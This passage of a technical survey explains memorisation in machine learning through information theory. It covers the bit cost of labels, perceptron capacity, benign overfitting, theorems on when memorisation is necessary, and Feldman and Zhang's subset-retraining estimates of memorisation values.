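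H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

If a medical label is "healthy" 95 per cent of the time and "ill" 5 per cent of the time, "healthy" takes 0.07 bits and "ill" takes 4.32, and the entropy is 0.29 bits. No code for a long list of independent draws can average fewer bits per item than the entropy.

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty, or entropy, left in Y once X is known. Shannon showed that it is never larger than H(Y) and equals it only when X and Y are independent. He also derived the chain rule, H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X), which means that describing X and Y together takes the bits needed for X plus the bits still needed for Y once X is known.

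A model sees the photograph whenever it has to produce the label, so a description of the labels can take the inputs X as given. The redundancy of n labels is the number of bits that coding them jointly saves over coding them one by one:

R = H(Y₁ | X) + … + H(Yₙ | X) − H(Y₁, …, Yₙ | X)

By the chain rule, the joint entropy is the sum of what each label still needs once the earlier labels are known. Hence

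R = Σ [H(Yᵢ | X) − H(Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁, X)]

Each bracket is the number of bits that the earlier labels save on label i. No bracket can be negative, so the redundancy is zero exactly when every bracket is zero. Since the order of the labels is arbitrary, any label could come last, so zero redundancy means that no label can be predicted any better from all the others together. Checking labels in pairs can miss redundancy. If two labels are fair coin tosses and a third records whether they match, no single label helps to predict another, but any two determine the third, and the redundancy is one bit.

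The six telephone extensions from the first section need about 79.7 bits. Their redundancy is 0.002 bits, and it arises only because no two people share a number. At the other extreme, suppose a learner knows that the labels A and B mark even and odd numbers, but not which letter means which. Six labels would take six bits separately but only one bit together, because the first label determines the rest.

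### The cost of 50,000 labels

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples in ten classes, the size of CIFAR-10. If the labels are independent and all classes are equally likely, the redundancy is zero and the labels need 50,000 × log₂10 ≈ 166,100 bits, or about 21 kilobytes. A cleverer code cannot do better, because there are 10^50,000 possible lists of labels and too few short descriptions for them. Fewer than one list in 500 has a description at least 10 bits shorter, and fewer than one in 500,000 has one at least 20 bits shorter.

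Now suppose that the labels follow a rule, except that a random 1 per cent of the examples have one of the nine other labels. Given the rule, it takes about 4,040 bits to specify which examples are exceptions and 500 × log₂9 ≈ 1,585 bits to specify their labels, so the total is the rule plus about 5,600 bits. Each exception takes about 11 bits, over three times as many as a random label, because the description has to give its position too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives English plurals as an example of a rule with exceptions in a post on how language models recall facts. Adding "s" usually works, but a model has to memorise exceptions such as "children".

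Allowing 10 per cent errors on random labels from ten classes saves at most 0.79 of the 3.32 bits needed to store each label exactly. For n examples, any list of labels differs in at most 10 per cent of places from about 2^(0.786n) others. The 0.786 is the entropy of the error pattern, made up of 0.469 bits per example for where the errors are and 0.317 for what the wrong labels are. A set of descriptions that covers all 10^n lists therefore needs at least 3.322 − 0.786 ≈ 2.54 bits per label. Storing eight labels in nine and guessing the rest, which also gives about 10 per cent errors, uses 2.95 bits per label.

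The table gives the number of bits for two sizes of training set, with an invented rule that takes 10,000 bits to describe.

| Labels to reproduce | 50,000 examples | 5 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random, exactly | 166,100 | 16,610,000 |
| Random, with 10% errors allowed | 126,800 | 12,680,000 |
| Rule with 1% exceptions | 15,600 | 572,000 |
| Rule without exceptions | 10,000 | 10,000 |

### From bits to the size of a model

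A model with P parameters of b bits each has 2^(Pb) possible settings, and each setting produces one list of labels for the given inputs. To fit every possible list of 50,000 labels in ten classes, the model needs P × b to be at least about 166,100. Doubling the number of arbitrary labels doubles this minimum. A rule takes the same number of bits however many examples it covers, so a model that has learned it does not have to grow with the data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses this contrast to characterise memorisation as the limiting case in which the length of a model's description grows with the dataset and not with the complexity of the regularities behind it.

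The minimum is small for an image network. A network with one 32-bit parameter per training image already has about ten times the necessary bits, so it is unsurprising that the networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels. Trained networks store fewer bits per parameter than the 32 available. *How much do language models memorize?* reports 3.6 bits per parameter for language models, and at that rate 50,000 random labels would need about 46,000 parameters.

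The minimum applies to the total number of bits, so in theory a network can have very few parameters if each holds many bits. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, constructed networks that fit N arbitrary labels with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their network first maps each input to a point on a line and divides the line into intervals. It stores the labels of all the examples in each interval, one after another, in one very long integer, and later layers read out the right digits. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) packs labels in the same way. With ten classes, a label takes four binary digits, so a 400-digit binary integer holds 100 labels. Each weight in the √N construction needs about √N bits. Vardi and colleagues proved that this precision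 is unavoidable, since a network with N^(1−ε) parameters needs about N^ε bits in each, for ε up to one half. With ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit weights, the number of parameters has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of arbitrary labels.

Entropy describes a distribution over lists of labels. For one particular list, such as the labels in a training set, the corresponding measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, used this measure to separate learning from memorisation. They define the complexity of a dataset as the smallest total number of bits needed to describe a model and correct its predictions of the labels. For N random labels in K classes, this is about N log₂K bits. They call such a dataset a complex memorisation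 task but a trivial learning task, since there is nothing to learn.

Achille and colleagues also ask how far the number of correction bits falls as the model is allowed to become more complex. It falls quickly at first, because a simple model handles the easy examples. Counting blue pixels, for example, separates most photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of fireplaces. Once the model has captured everything that the examples share, each further bit of model removes only one bit of correction, the worst possible rate. With random labels, the rate is one for one from the start. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, but they measured a computable version with neural networks. The curve of correction bits against model complexity changed slope sharply on common datasets and was a straight line for random labels.

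*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) connects program length to weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. Its theorem covers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store weights at a fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest total weight size of a network that computes it approaches K / log₂K, measured in units of the smallest nonzero weight. The logarithm appears because the position of a nonzero weight among the zeros also carries information. For 50,000 random labels the formula gives about 9,600 units, although it is exact only in the limit of large K. If the labels follow a fixed rule, the figure does not grow with the number of examples. The theorem describes the smallest network that exists, which training may not find.

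### The capacity of a linear classifier

The oldest exact results on storing arbitrary labels concern the linear classifier, which multiplies d input numbers by d weights, adds the products and uses the sign of the sum to choose between two labels. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, proved that this classifier can store about two random labels per weight, a result usually cited from a 1965 paper. The proof calculates C(N, d), the number of ways of labelling N inputs that some choice of weights can reproduce.

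Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Add one new input to the N existing ones. Every reproducible labelling of the old inputs extends to at least one labelling of all N + 1. It extends to two if some boundary that separates the old inputs correctly can pass through the new one, because a slight tilt then puts the new input on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so there are C(N, d − 1) such labellings. Hence

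C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

which leads to

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

At N = 2d the bracket contains exactly half of a row of binomial coefficients, so the classifier can reproduce half of the 2^N labellings. With four inputs and two weights, for example, it can reproduce 8 of 16. For large d, this fraction falls sharply as N passes 2d. A classifier with 1,000 weights can reproduce about 99 per cent of the labellings of 1,900 inputs but only 1.5 per cent of the labellings of 2,100.

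The same count shows when fitted labels constrain the labels of new inputs. A new input is ambiguous if the classifier could give it either label while still fitting the training set. Averaged over the reproducible labellings, the probability that a new input is ambiguous is C(N, d − 1) / C(N, d). When d is large, this probability stays close to 1 until there are two examples per weight, then falls as 1/(N/d − 1), reaching 10 per cent at 11 examples per weight. Below capacity, the classifier can store the training labels, but almost every new input remains ambiguous. Far above capacity, it can almost never fit random labels, so if it does fit the training set, the labels very probably follow a pattern it can represent. If the labels come from a linear rule, it can fit any number of examples.

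In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the figure of two by a different method. She calculated the share of all weight settings that fit a set of random labels and found the point where that share falls to zero. The Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues reduces to Gardner's problem when every label is random.

The figure depends on several assumptions:

- The labels are independent coin tosses. Gardner (1987) found that the capacity is higher when the patterns are correlated. In that setting the patterns supply the desired outputs as well as the inputs, so the correlation also makes the labels lopsided, and lopsided labels carry less information each.
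- The inputs are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. Even then the capacity can fall below two if similar inputs have different labels, according to *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron*, although it cannot fall below one.
- The weights have unlimited precision. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the counting argument allows at most one label per weight. In 1989 Krauth and Mézard conjectured that the true limit is about 0.833. Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024), in *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron*, proved that it is at most 0.847, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) proves the conjectured value under a stated mathematical condition.

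Cover's result is also about a single layer of weights. For deep networks there is no comparably exact figure, only orders of magnitude such as those of Vardi and colleagues.

### Pseudo-random labels

So far, "not inferable" and "not compressible" have meant the same thing. Pseudo-random labels, which Feldman uses as an example of labels that no efficient learner can predict, appear to be a counterexample. Suppose a function with a secret 128-bit key assigns one of ten labels to every input. The inputs and the key determine all 50,000 labels, so the labels' joint entropy given the inputs is at most 128 bits. Taken separately, the labels have about 3.32 bits of entropy each, or about 166,000 bits in total, and almost all of this is redundant. About 40 labels are enough to identify the key and so predict the rest, but trying every possible key at a trillion a second would take about 10^19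 years. Cryptographers design such functions so that no method of finding the key is fast enough to be practical.

These labels have a short description, but no efficient learner can find it. Suppose an efficient learner could regularly return a compact, fast model that reproduced the labels in 20 bits fewer than random labels need. Anyone could then use it to test whether a list of labels was random. By the counting argument, it would compress a truly random list by that much less than once in 500,000 attempts, so regular success would show that the labels came from the function. But by definition, no efficient test can tell a pseudo-random function's outputs from random ones, so no such learner can exist.

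Inferability and compressibility therefore match as long as the same limit on computing applies to both. A learner with unlimited time could infer and compress the pseudo-random labels, while an efficient learner can do neither. Redundancy as defined above assumes unlimited computing time. If it is zero, no learner can use some labels to predict others, but a large redundancy does not guarantee that a practical learner can. The limits on model size need the same qualification, because Musat's theorem implies that a small network can reproduce the pseudo-random labels, but an efficient training method could not find that network.

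### Skewed labels and linked facts

Labels can also be compressible without giving any information about one another. If 95 per cent of 50,000 patients are healthy and their labels are independent, the labels take about 14,300 bits to encode, compared with 50,000 for fair coin tosses. Their redundancy is still zero, because the separate entropies of the labels, about 0.29 bits each, add up to the same total. Shannon used "redundancy" differently, for the percentage by which a source's entropy falls short of the highest its symbols allow, which he put at roughly half for ordinary English. In that sense the patients' labels are 71 per cent redundant.

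Google DeepMind's team defines a memorisation task as one where the training data give no advantage on new examples beyond knowledge of how common each answer is, which allows for skewed labels. The skew affects which labels a model has to memorise. A learner that always answers "healthy" is right about 95 per cent of the patients without storing anything about individuals, so the healthy patients' memorisation values are near zero. It would have to memorise only the labels of the 2,500 ill patients. If the learner did not know the proportion beforehand, each label would help slightly in predicting the others, but a few hundred would be enough to estimate the proportion and the rest would add almost nothing.

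The team also describes a case where two facts about each item are correlated. Every point has a colour and a shape, both apparently arbitrary, but blue points are nearly always circles and red points nearly always crosses. If the pairing holds for 95 per cent of points and both colours are equally common, storing both facts takes about 1.29 bits per point instead of 2. This redundancy lies within each point, so a thousand stored points don't help predict the colour of the next one unless its shape is already known.

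### Storing labels without the inputs

A model can memorise a label while storing very little about the input. The raw pixels of the CIFAR-10 images take about 1.2 billion bits, over 7,000 times as many as the labels. The network constructed by Vardi and colleagues identifies each input by its rounded position on a line. If the longest image vector is ten times as long as the smallest distance between two images, storing this position takes about 45 bits per image, compared with 24,576 for the pixels.

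With only two labels, even these 45 bits are unnecessary. A fixed function can compute a random-looking string of 50,020 bits from each image, and only one further string of the same length needs to be stored. The label is "yes" if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and "no" if it is even. Finding a stored string that gives all 50,000 labels correctly means solving 50,000 linear equations in 50,020 unknown bits, and the chance that no solution exists is less than one in a million. The stored string is only 20 bits longer than the list of labels. It is useless for any other image, because changing one pixel changes the computed string and makes the answer arbitrary.

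That kind of storage satisfies the definition of label memorisation but lacks the coupling that Feldman's theory requires. For coupling, the model needs to retain something about what the example looks like. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) analyses how much it needs to retain. When there are few examples of a rare kind, each resembles new members only weakly, so a learner has to use all of these weak resemblances and memorise almost all the features of each example. With more examples, it can average out their peculiarities and memorise only the most informative features. Storing the label of a rare example may take only three bits, but storing enough to predict the labels of similar inputs can take many more.

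### Long-tailed data

In long-tailed data, labels within a subpopulation are almost completely redundant, since one example's label determines the rest, but labels from different rare subpopulations may have no redundancy at all. In Feldman's Zipf example, the 50,000 training examples come from about 12,720 different points. If each point has an independent label from ten classes, the labels need 12,720 × 3.32 ≈ 42,300 bits, a quarter of what 50,000 random labels would need. The reduction comes entirely from repeated points.

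| Appearances in the training set | Number of points | Bits for their labels | Share of new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 4,200 | 14,000 | 75% |
| One | 8,520 | 28,300 | 8% |
| None | 37,280 | 0 | 17% |

Singletons make up 17 per cent of the training examples but account for two thirds of the bits. A bit used on the labels of repeated points improves performance on new data about 19 times as much as a bit used on the labels of singletons. A model without room for all the labels would do best to drop those of singletons first, which would free only about three bits each. In the terms of Achille and colleagues, singletons belong to the final stage, where each bit added to the model reduces the correction by one bit. With random labels, the bits added at this stage do not improve performance on new data, but here they reduce the test error by the 7.2 percentage points calculated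 earlier.

In real data, other subpopulations usually give at least a little information about a rare subpopulation's label. Feldman's model allows for this, because similar subpopulations can be likely to share a label. An unfamiliar bird photographed from an odd angle, for example, may still look more like other birds than like planes. If the other examples make one of ten labels 60 per cent likely and the remaining nine equally likely, the label needs 2.24 bits on average instead of 3.32.

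## Mathematical results on when memorisation helps, is optional or does harm

In the basic version of Feldman's model, fitting a singleton with a correct label improves predictions for its own subpopulation and does not affect predictions for any other. In other mathematical models, a fitted label can distort other predictions or have no effect on any of them.

### Fitting noise without harm

Benign overfitting is the main rival explanation of why networks can interpolate and still predict well. On this account, a model can fit every training label, including the noise, without doing much worse on new inputs. Theorists have studied it mostly in linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's features. With more weights than training examples, the model can usually fit the training labels exactly.

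Suppose that a few features determine the answer and a learner has found the right weights for them. Each input also has a million irrelevant features, each +1 or −1 at random. To fit the noise in one training label, the learner can give every irrelevant feature a tiny extra weight, with signs chosen so that all million contributions push the prediction the same way in that example. In a new input, about half of them push the other way, so they nearly cancel and only about 0.1 per cent of the correction remains. If the learner does this for 1,000 training examples, it memorises the noise in all their labels, but its predictions on new inputs typically change by only about 3 per cent of the typical noise in one label.

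In Feldman's theory, a memorised label helps because it carries over to similar inputs, whereas in benign overfitting, memorised noise is harmless because it does not carry over. A learner that ignored the million features would also predict slightly better than the one that interpolates, so benign overfitting does not show that any learner needs to memorise. Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, similarly describe the literature on benign overfitting as showing that overfitting is not harmful but perhaps not necessary. Farné and colleagues add that some regularisation can improve on the interpolating solution within the same family of models. Both accounts can be true of one dataset if a network fits noise harmlessly on common examples and stores useful labels for rare ones.

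### How much noise the best learner fits

Cheng and Barber study a linear model in which memorisation can be necessary or harmful, depending on the data. Each of n training labels is a weighted sum of d features plus random noise of variance σ², with d at least as large as n. The true weights come from a known probability distribution, the prior. The training error is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the noisy labels. The true weights fit none of the noise, so their training error is σ². A model with a much lower training error has therefore fitted some of the noise.

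The posterior mean gives the best predictions. It is the average of all possible weights, each counted according to its probability given the data. Cheng and Barber prove that a learner whose training error differs from that of the posterior mean must predict worse on new inputs, by an amount that grows with the difference. Calculating the training error of the posterior mean is therefore enough to find out how closely a good learner should fit its data.

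The calculation is short if each label y is a single weight plus noise and the weights have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior with variance V. The posterior mean is y × V/(V + σ²), which leaves y × σ²/(V + σ²) unfitted. Since y has variance V + σ², the training error is

σ⁴ / (V + σ²)

which is a share σ²/(V + σ²) of the noise level. With V = 1, the best learner leaves 1 per cent of the noise level unfitted if σ² = 0.01, half of it if σ² = 1, and 99 per cent if σ² = 100.

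For other priors, the training error of the posterior mean lies between σ⁴/(V + σ²) and σ⁴/(1/J + σ²). Here V is the average variance of the labels before noise, and J is the Fisher information, which is large when the prior has sharp peaks. 1/J is never larger than V, and the two are equal only in the Gaussian case. This gives two thresholds:

- If σ² is below 1/J, any learner with a training error above Jσ⁴ predicts worse than the best one. Cheng and Barber call memorisation necessary here.
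- If σ² is above V, any learner with a training error below σ² − V predicts worse than the best one. Here overfitting is harmful.

These requirements are weak near the thresholds and strict only far from them. At σ² = 1/J, for example, the first requirement rules out only training errors above the full noise level. Between the thresholds, the best amount of fitting can rise and fall as the noise grows. Cheng and Barber leave a general rule for that range as an open problem.

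The shape of the prior can matter as much as the noise. Suppose again that σ² = 0.01, but now 99 per cent of the weights are close to zero (variance 0.0001) and 1 per cent are large (variance 100), so the average variance is still about 1. The best learner treats small labels as noise and predicts almost zero for them, so its training error is about 98 per cent of the noise level, compared with 1 per cent under the Gaussian prior. Under this prior the learner can predict most labels before seeing them, whereas under the Gaussian prior only the label gives any information about its weight.

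Feldman's theorem for noisy labels follows the same logic, since a learner should fit an observed label unless other evidence outweighs it. But Cheng and Barber's best learner has to know the prior, while Feldman's does not need to know the list of frequencies. Cheng and Barber's theorem is also about the total training error, so it does not identify which labels to fit. Because they require a smooth prior, near-interpolation becomes necessary again once the noise is small enough, even for the second prior, which is nearly flat at a small enough scale.

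### Storing facts alongside a rule

Cheng and Barber score learners only on new inputs. Farné and colleagues also score recall in their Rules-and-Facts model, where a hidden rule sets most labels and coin tosses set the remaining share, ε. The generalisation error is the error rate on new inputs, and the memorisation error is the error rate on the training examples labelled by coin toss. A learner that had learned the rule perfectly and nothing else would have a generalisation error of zero and a memorisation error of 50 per cent.

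Farné and colleagues solve the model exactly in the limit of very long inputs. The regularisation strength λ sets how heavily training penalises large weights. For a linear classifier with ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 training examples for each number in the input, the memorisation error is lowest when λ is close to zero and the generalisation error is lowest at an intermediate λ. No λ makes both errors reasonably low.

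Kernel methods can do better. They label an input by comparing it with every training input, using a similarity function K(ρ). The overlap ρ is 1 between an input and itself and close to 0 between two unrelated random inputs. Only two properties of K affect the errors:

μ₁² = K′(0)

μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The first is how quickly similarity rises with a small overlap, which the model uses to learn the rule. The second is the extra similarity that an input has only with itself. This lets the model memorise each training example with little effect on other predictions, much like the million irrelevant features in the regression example.

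With the squared loss, the solution of Farné and colleagues implies that the generalisation error is lowest when

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² × [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]

Both terms on the left keep the learned rule from following the tossed labels too closely, but only λ reduces recall. At ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.94 μ₁². With λ close to zero, a kernel with μ⋆² = 0.94 μ₁² therefore learns the rule as well as any in this family and recalls every fact. Its generalisation error is 20.8 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for the best possible method. If μ⋆² is smaller, the learner needs a positive λ to learn the rule equally well, and it forgets some facts. If μ⋆² is larger, it recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well. The ratio of μ⋆² to μ₁² is 0.36 for the kernel based on the common ReLU activation function and 0.09 for the one based on erf, also common, and the ReLU kernel comes much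 closer to combining full recall with the lowest error in the family.

The match is less exact for the hinge loss, another standard training objective, since the lowest generalisation error then requires some loss of recall. As the number of examples per input dimension, α, grows, the generalisation error of every kernel method trained with the squared loss falls as 1/√α, whatever the regularisation, while the best possible error falls as 1/α. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data with these kernel methods, compared with twice as much at the best possible rate. Whether a neural network can reach the faster rate and still recall the facts is an open question.

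To test the theory on photographs, Farné and colleagues built a training set from CIFAR-10 in which cats had the label +1, dogs −1, and automobiles, a fifth of the examples, random labels. A kernel method showed a similar trade-off. For neural networks, they used 6,144 of these images, including 1,228 automobiles, and refitted only the last layer with different amounts of regularisation. With an untrained two-layer network, the last layer that did best on new cats and dogs failed to reproduce a substantial share of the automobile labels. Training the two-layer network reduced this trade-off. With a trained four-layer network, the last layer that did best on new images also reproduced every random label.

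In the theory, however, an input gives no indication of whether its label is a fact, whereas a network can distinguish an automobile from a cat or a dog. That probably makes it easier to store the random labels without disturbing the rule. The networks also differed in more than depth, and Farné and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to depth alone.

### Combining features seen once

Storing a rare example can help with inputs unlike any in the training set if the model can reuse parts of the example. Zhou and colleagues' linear model does this by learning a rare feature's weight from a single example. If the example's label is 5.3 and its common features account for 3.1, the model gives the rare feature a weight of 2.2, which includes any noise in the label. With 1,000 rare features seen once each, the model can handle 499,500 pairs of them, almost none of which occurred in training.

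This kind of memorisation is not benign when labels are noisy, because the noise in the single label goes into the weight and affects every later input with that feature. For inputs that combine t rare features, each seen once, the expected squared error is roughly tσ², ignoring a logarithmic factor. Leaving the weight at zero would usually be worse. In the example, that would add 2.2² = 4.84 to the squared error, while fitting a label with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25. As in Cheng and Barber's model, fitting is better when the noise is small compared with the error from leaving the weight at zero. Zhou and colleagues note that memorisation can hurt when rare features are mislabelled or happen to coincide with other features.

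Their proof requires that rare features seldom occur together in one training example. If the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i^a, a must exceed 1 without noise and 2 with noise. Zipf's law, where a = 1, meets neither condition, and errors were higher in simulations with a = 1.

Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence beyond linear models, from networks trained to add the values of three small images. Ten drawings of characters from other alphabets, with values from 0 to 9, each appeared only once among a large number of handwritten digits. The table gives the test loss on inputs with two of these characters, with no weight decay and with strong weight decay. The networks trained with no weight decay memorised the training set.

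| How the network combines the three images | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs, added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate features, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate features, then a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All three as one picture | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Strong weight decay raised the training loss from at most 0.002 to only 0.02–0.05. This average barely reflects the loss on the characters, because at most ten training examples contained one. The test used the same ten drawings as the training set, so it shows that networks can recombine stored images, but not that they would recognise a new drawing of the same character.

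### Storing the inputs as well as the labels

Storing an input can take thousands of bits, compared with only a few for a label. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that in some problems an accurate model must store a large part of the inputs too. They measured how many bits an observer could learn about the training set from the model. The observer already knows the true data distribution, so the measure counts only information peculiar to the training examples.

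Their first problem is an abstract version of predicting text. Each subpopulation has a hidden string of d random bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's name, a random number of bits from the start of its string, and the next bit as the label. Each bit has a small chance of being wrong. If there are as many examples as subpopulations, and all subpopulations are equally frequent, about 37 per cent of them appear exactly once. At test time, the model receives a name and a new opening stretch of random length, and has to predict the next bit. For a subpopulation seen once, the training example is long enough to contain the answer about half the time. Otherwise, the model can only guess. If d = 1,000, a subpopulation's only example contains about 500 bits on average, and any of them could be the answer at test time.

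The proof treats learning as a game in which Alice holds the training examples and sends Bob one message, the model. Bob then has to answer a test question. Suppose that he is right 99 per cent of the time when Alice's example contains the answer. By the chain rule, Bob's remaining uncertainty about her example is the sum of his uncertainty about each bit, given the message and the earlier bits. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a limit on uncertainty, shows that the average uncertainty per bit is at most about 0.08 bits. The message must therefore contain at least about 92 per cent of the example, or 460 of the 500 bits. The argument holds for any type of model or training method. Because the subpopulations are independent, the requirements for different singletons add up.

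If the training bits contain no errors, all of this information is about the hidden strings, so an observer who already knows the strings learns nothing from it. If 5 per cent of the bits are wrong, the learner has to store the errors with the rest, because it has only one copy of each singleton and cannot tell which bits to correct. An observer who knows the true string can then identify the errors. They amount to 0.29 bits of information per stored bit, or about 143 bits per singleton. As the learner's accuracy approaches the optimum, its model must reveal almost all of this information.

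The second problem resembles image classification. Each example is a list of d yes-or-no features, and its label is the name of its cluster. Each cluster fixes the values of a small random selection of features, and the rest are random. With 1,000 singletons and 10,000 features, a cluster might fix about 350. A new member would then match the stored example of its cluster on about 5,175 features, compared with about 5,000 for an unrelated example, give or take 50. This difference is only just enough to pick the right cluster out of 1,000. A learner with one example of a cluster cannot tell which 350 features are fixed, and it loses accuracy if it discards many features at random. Brown and colleagues prove that the model must store a constant fraction of all the bits. They conjecture that it must store nearly all of them, as in the text problem.

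A model may store a lot of information that no one can extract efficiently. In experiments with synthetic cluster data, however, Brown and colleagues used only the outputs of logistic regression models and neural networks to recover, on average, more than 97 per cent of the bits of singletons.

Like Feldman, they assume that the learner has no advance information about which subpopulations will appear, and they base their conclusions on singletons. They also assume that subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption, provided that each example mixes useful and useless information that the learner cannot separate.

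### How the requirement shrinks as examples accumulate

The results of Brown and colleagues depend on singletons, which disappear with enough data. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* measures memorisation between these two extremes. The task is to distinguish members of one cluster from background examples, given n examples from that cluster. Excess memorisation is the information the model contains about its training examples minus the information it contains about the cluster.

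The proof uses a strong form of the data processing inequality. The ordinary inequality is that processing data cannot add information about their source, and the strong form guarantees that at least a known fraction of the information is lost. A model can classify a new member reliably only if it contains some minimum amount of information about that member, all of which has to come through the training examples. If each bit about the training examples gives at most a fraction r of a bit about a new member, the model has to store on the order of 1/r bits about them.

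In the main example, each data point has d numerical features, and the cluster's centre shifts each feature slightly, just enough for a learner to succeed with one member of the cluster. The correlation between two members on any one feature is then about 1/√d, and r is about the square of this, 1/d, so the model has to store on the order of d bits. If the learner averages n members, the random variation partly cancels, r rises to about n/d, and the requirement falls to about d/n bits. With d = 10,000, and ignoring constants, this is 10,000 bits for one member, 1,000 for ten and 100 for a hundred. The paper shows that simple algorithms come within logarithmic factors of this bound for n up to √d. In this problem, more data is therefore the only way to reduce memorisation without losing accuracy.

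The requirement falls much faster in the cluster problem of Brown and colleagues, roughly as d/2^(2n), so each new example cuts it to about a quarter. An irrelevant feature has an even chance of differing in the next example, in which case the learner can discard it. Each new example therefore halves the number of features that might be relevant and doubles the chance that any one of them is. This makes each stored feature about four times as informative, so the learner needs a quarter as many.

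The paper extends the analysis to mixtures of many clusters with different frequencies, as in Feldman's model. Brown and colleagues count only clusters with one training example, but in this paper every cluster adds to the requirement by an amount that depends on how many examples it has, and those with the fewest add the most.

### Compressing a model after training

Liu, Fan and Gündüz review these results in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) and warn that the necessity of memorisation "should not be interpreted too broadly". They base this on *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025), in which Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi respond to a 2024 theorem by Attias and colleagues.

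In that theorem, a learner sees n examples, each a long list of numbers, and returns a vector of length at most 1 that should point in the same direction as the average example. The loss on an example is minus its dot product with the returned vector. Attias and colleagues proved that for every accurate learner there is a data distribution under which an adversary who has the model can identify a large share of the training examples, while almost never mistaking a new example for one of them.

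Sefidgaran and colleagues project the output of any such learner onto random directions, whose number is proportional to log n, then add noise and project it back. The compressed output contains too little information to record which examples were in the training set. If an adversary still flags a fixed share of the training examples with some probability, it must also flag many new ones. Liu and colleagues strengthen this by showing that the adversary must flag nearly as large a share of the new examples, nearly as often. Compression barely changes the average gap between test and training loss, and Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation.

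A small gap does not guarantee good accuracy, however. A learner that always returned a vector of zeros would have no gap and memorise nothing, but it would be useless. The compressed model does better. Averaged over the random directions, it equals the original vector, so with this loss its average test loss is the same. But it exceeds the limit on length, because restoring a vector on average from a few random directions requires scaling it up. With 1,000 examples in the dimensions that the theorem of Attias and colleagues assumes, a vector of length 1 would become tens of thousands of times longer. Their theorem covers only learners that stay within the limit, so the two results do not conflict.

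Liu and colleagues conclude that whether memorisation is avoidable depends on its definition and on how the model represents what it has learned. The compression result concerns whether an adversary can identify training examples, not whether a model has to store labels. Feldman's bound still applies to a learner that compresses its output, because it applies to every learner.

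## Retraining experiments that measure memorisation and its benefit

In Feldman's theorem, the extra error from not memorising depends on the frequencies of subpopulations, which nobody can determine from a collection of photographs. Feldman and Zhang therefore consider the theory impossible to verify directly. They instead tested its consequences by training thousands of image classifiers on different parts of the same dataset and comparing which images each one classified correctly.

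### The cost of leaving out one example at a time

A memorisation value is the difference between the probability that a model gives an example its label when trained with that example and the probability when trained without it. Estimating each probability with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs. The same runs on the full dataset can be used for every example, but each example needs its own set of runs without it, so a dataset of n examples requires about n/σ² runs. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that is about five million runs.

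Feldman and Zhang avoid this cost by leaving out many examples at a time:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training set, each containing 70 per cent of the examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each example, find the share of models that give it its label among those that trained on it, and subtract the same share among those that did not.

Every model now contributes to the estimate for every example. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 train on any given example and 1,200 do not. They prove that the expected squared error of the estimate is at most

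1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

where p is the smaller of the two shares, here 0.3. The typical error is therefore at most 0.035 with 4,000 models and 0.049 with 2,000. Leaving out one CIFAR-100 image at a time would take about 42 million runs to guarantee the same precision.

The method estimates the memorisation value averaged over random subsets of the data, which differs slightly from the value for the full training set. If a training image has one near-twin in the training set, leaving out only that image changes little, because the network can still learn the label from the twin. But about 30 per cent of the subsets that omit the image also omit the twin, so the estimated value can be as high as 0.3. Larger subsets would reduce this effect but leave fewer models trained without a given example, and Feldman and Zhang chose 70 per cent as a compromise. Training on less data also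 lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-100, networks trained on 70 per cent of the images averaged 72.3 per cent accuracy on the test set, compared with about 76 per cent for a network trained on all of them.

### Removing the memorised examples

About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training images had memorisation values of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images had values of at least 0.25. Images with values near 0 were typical of their class, while those with values near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

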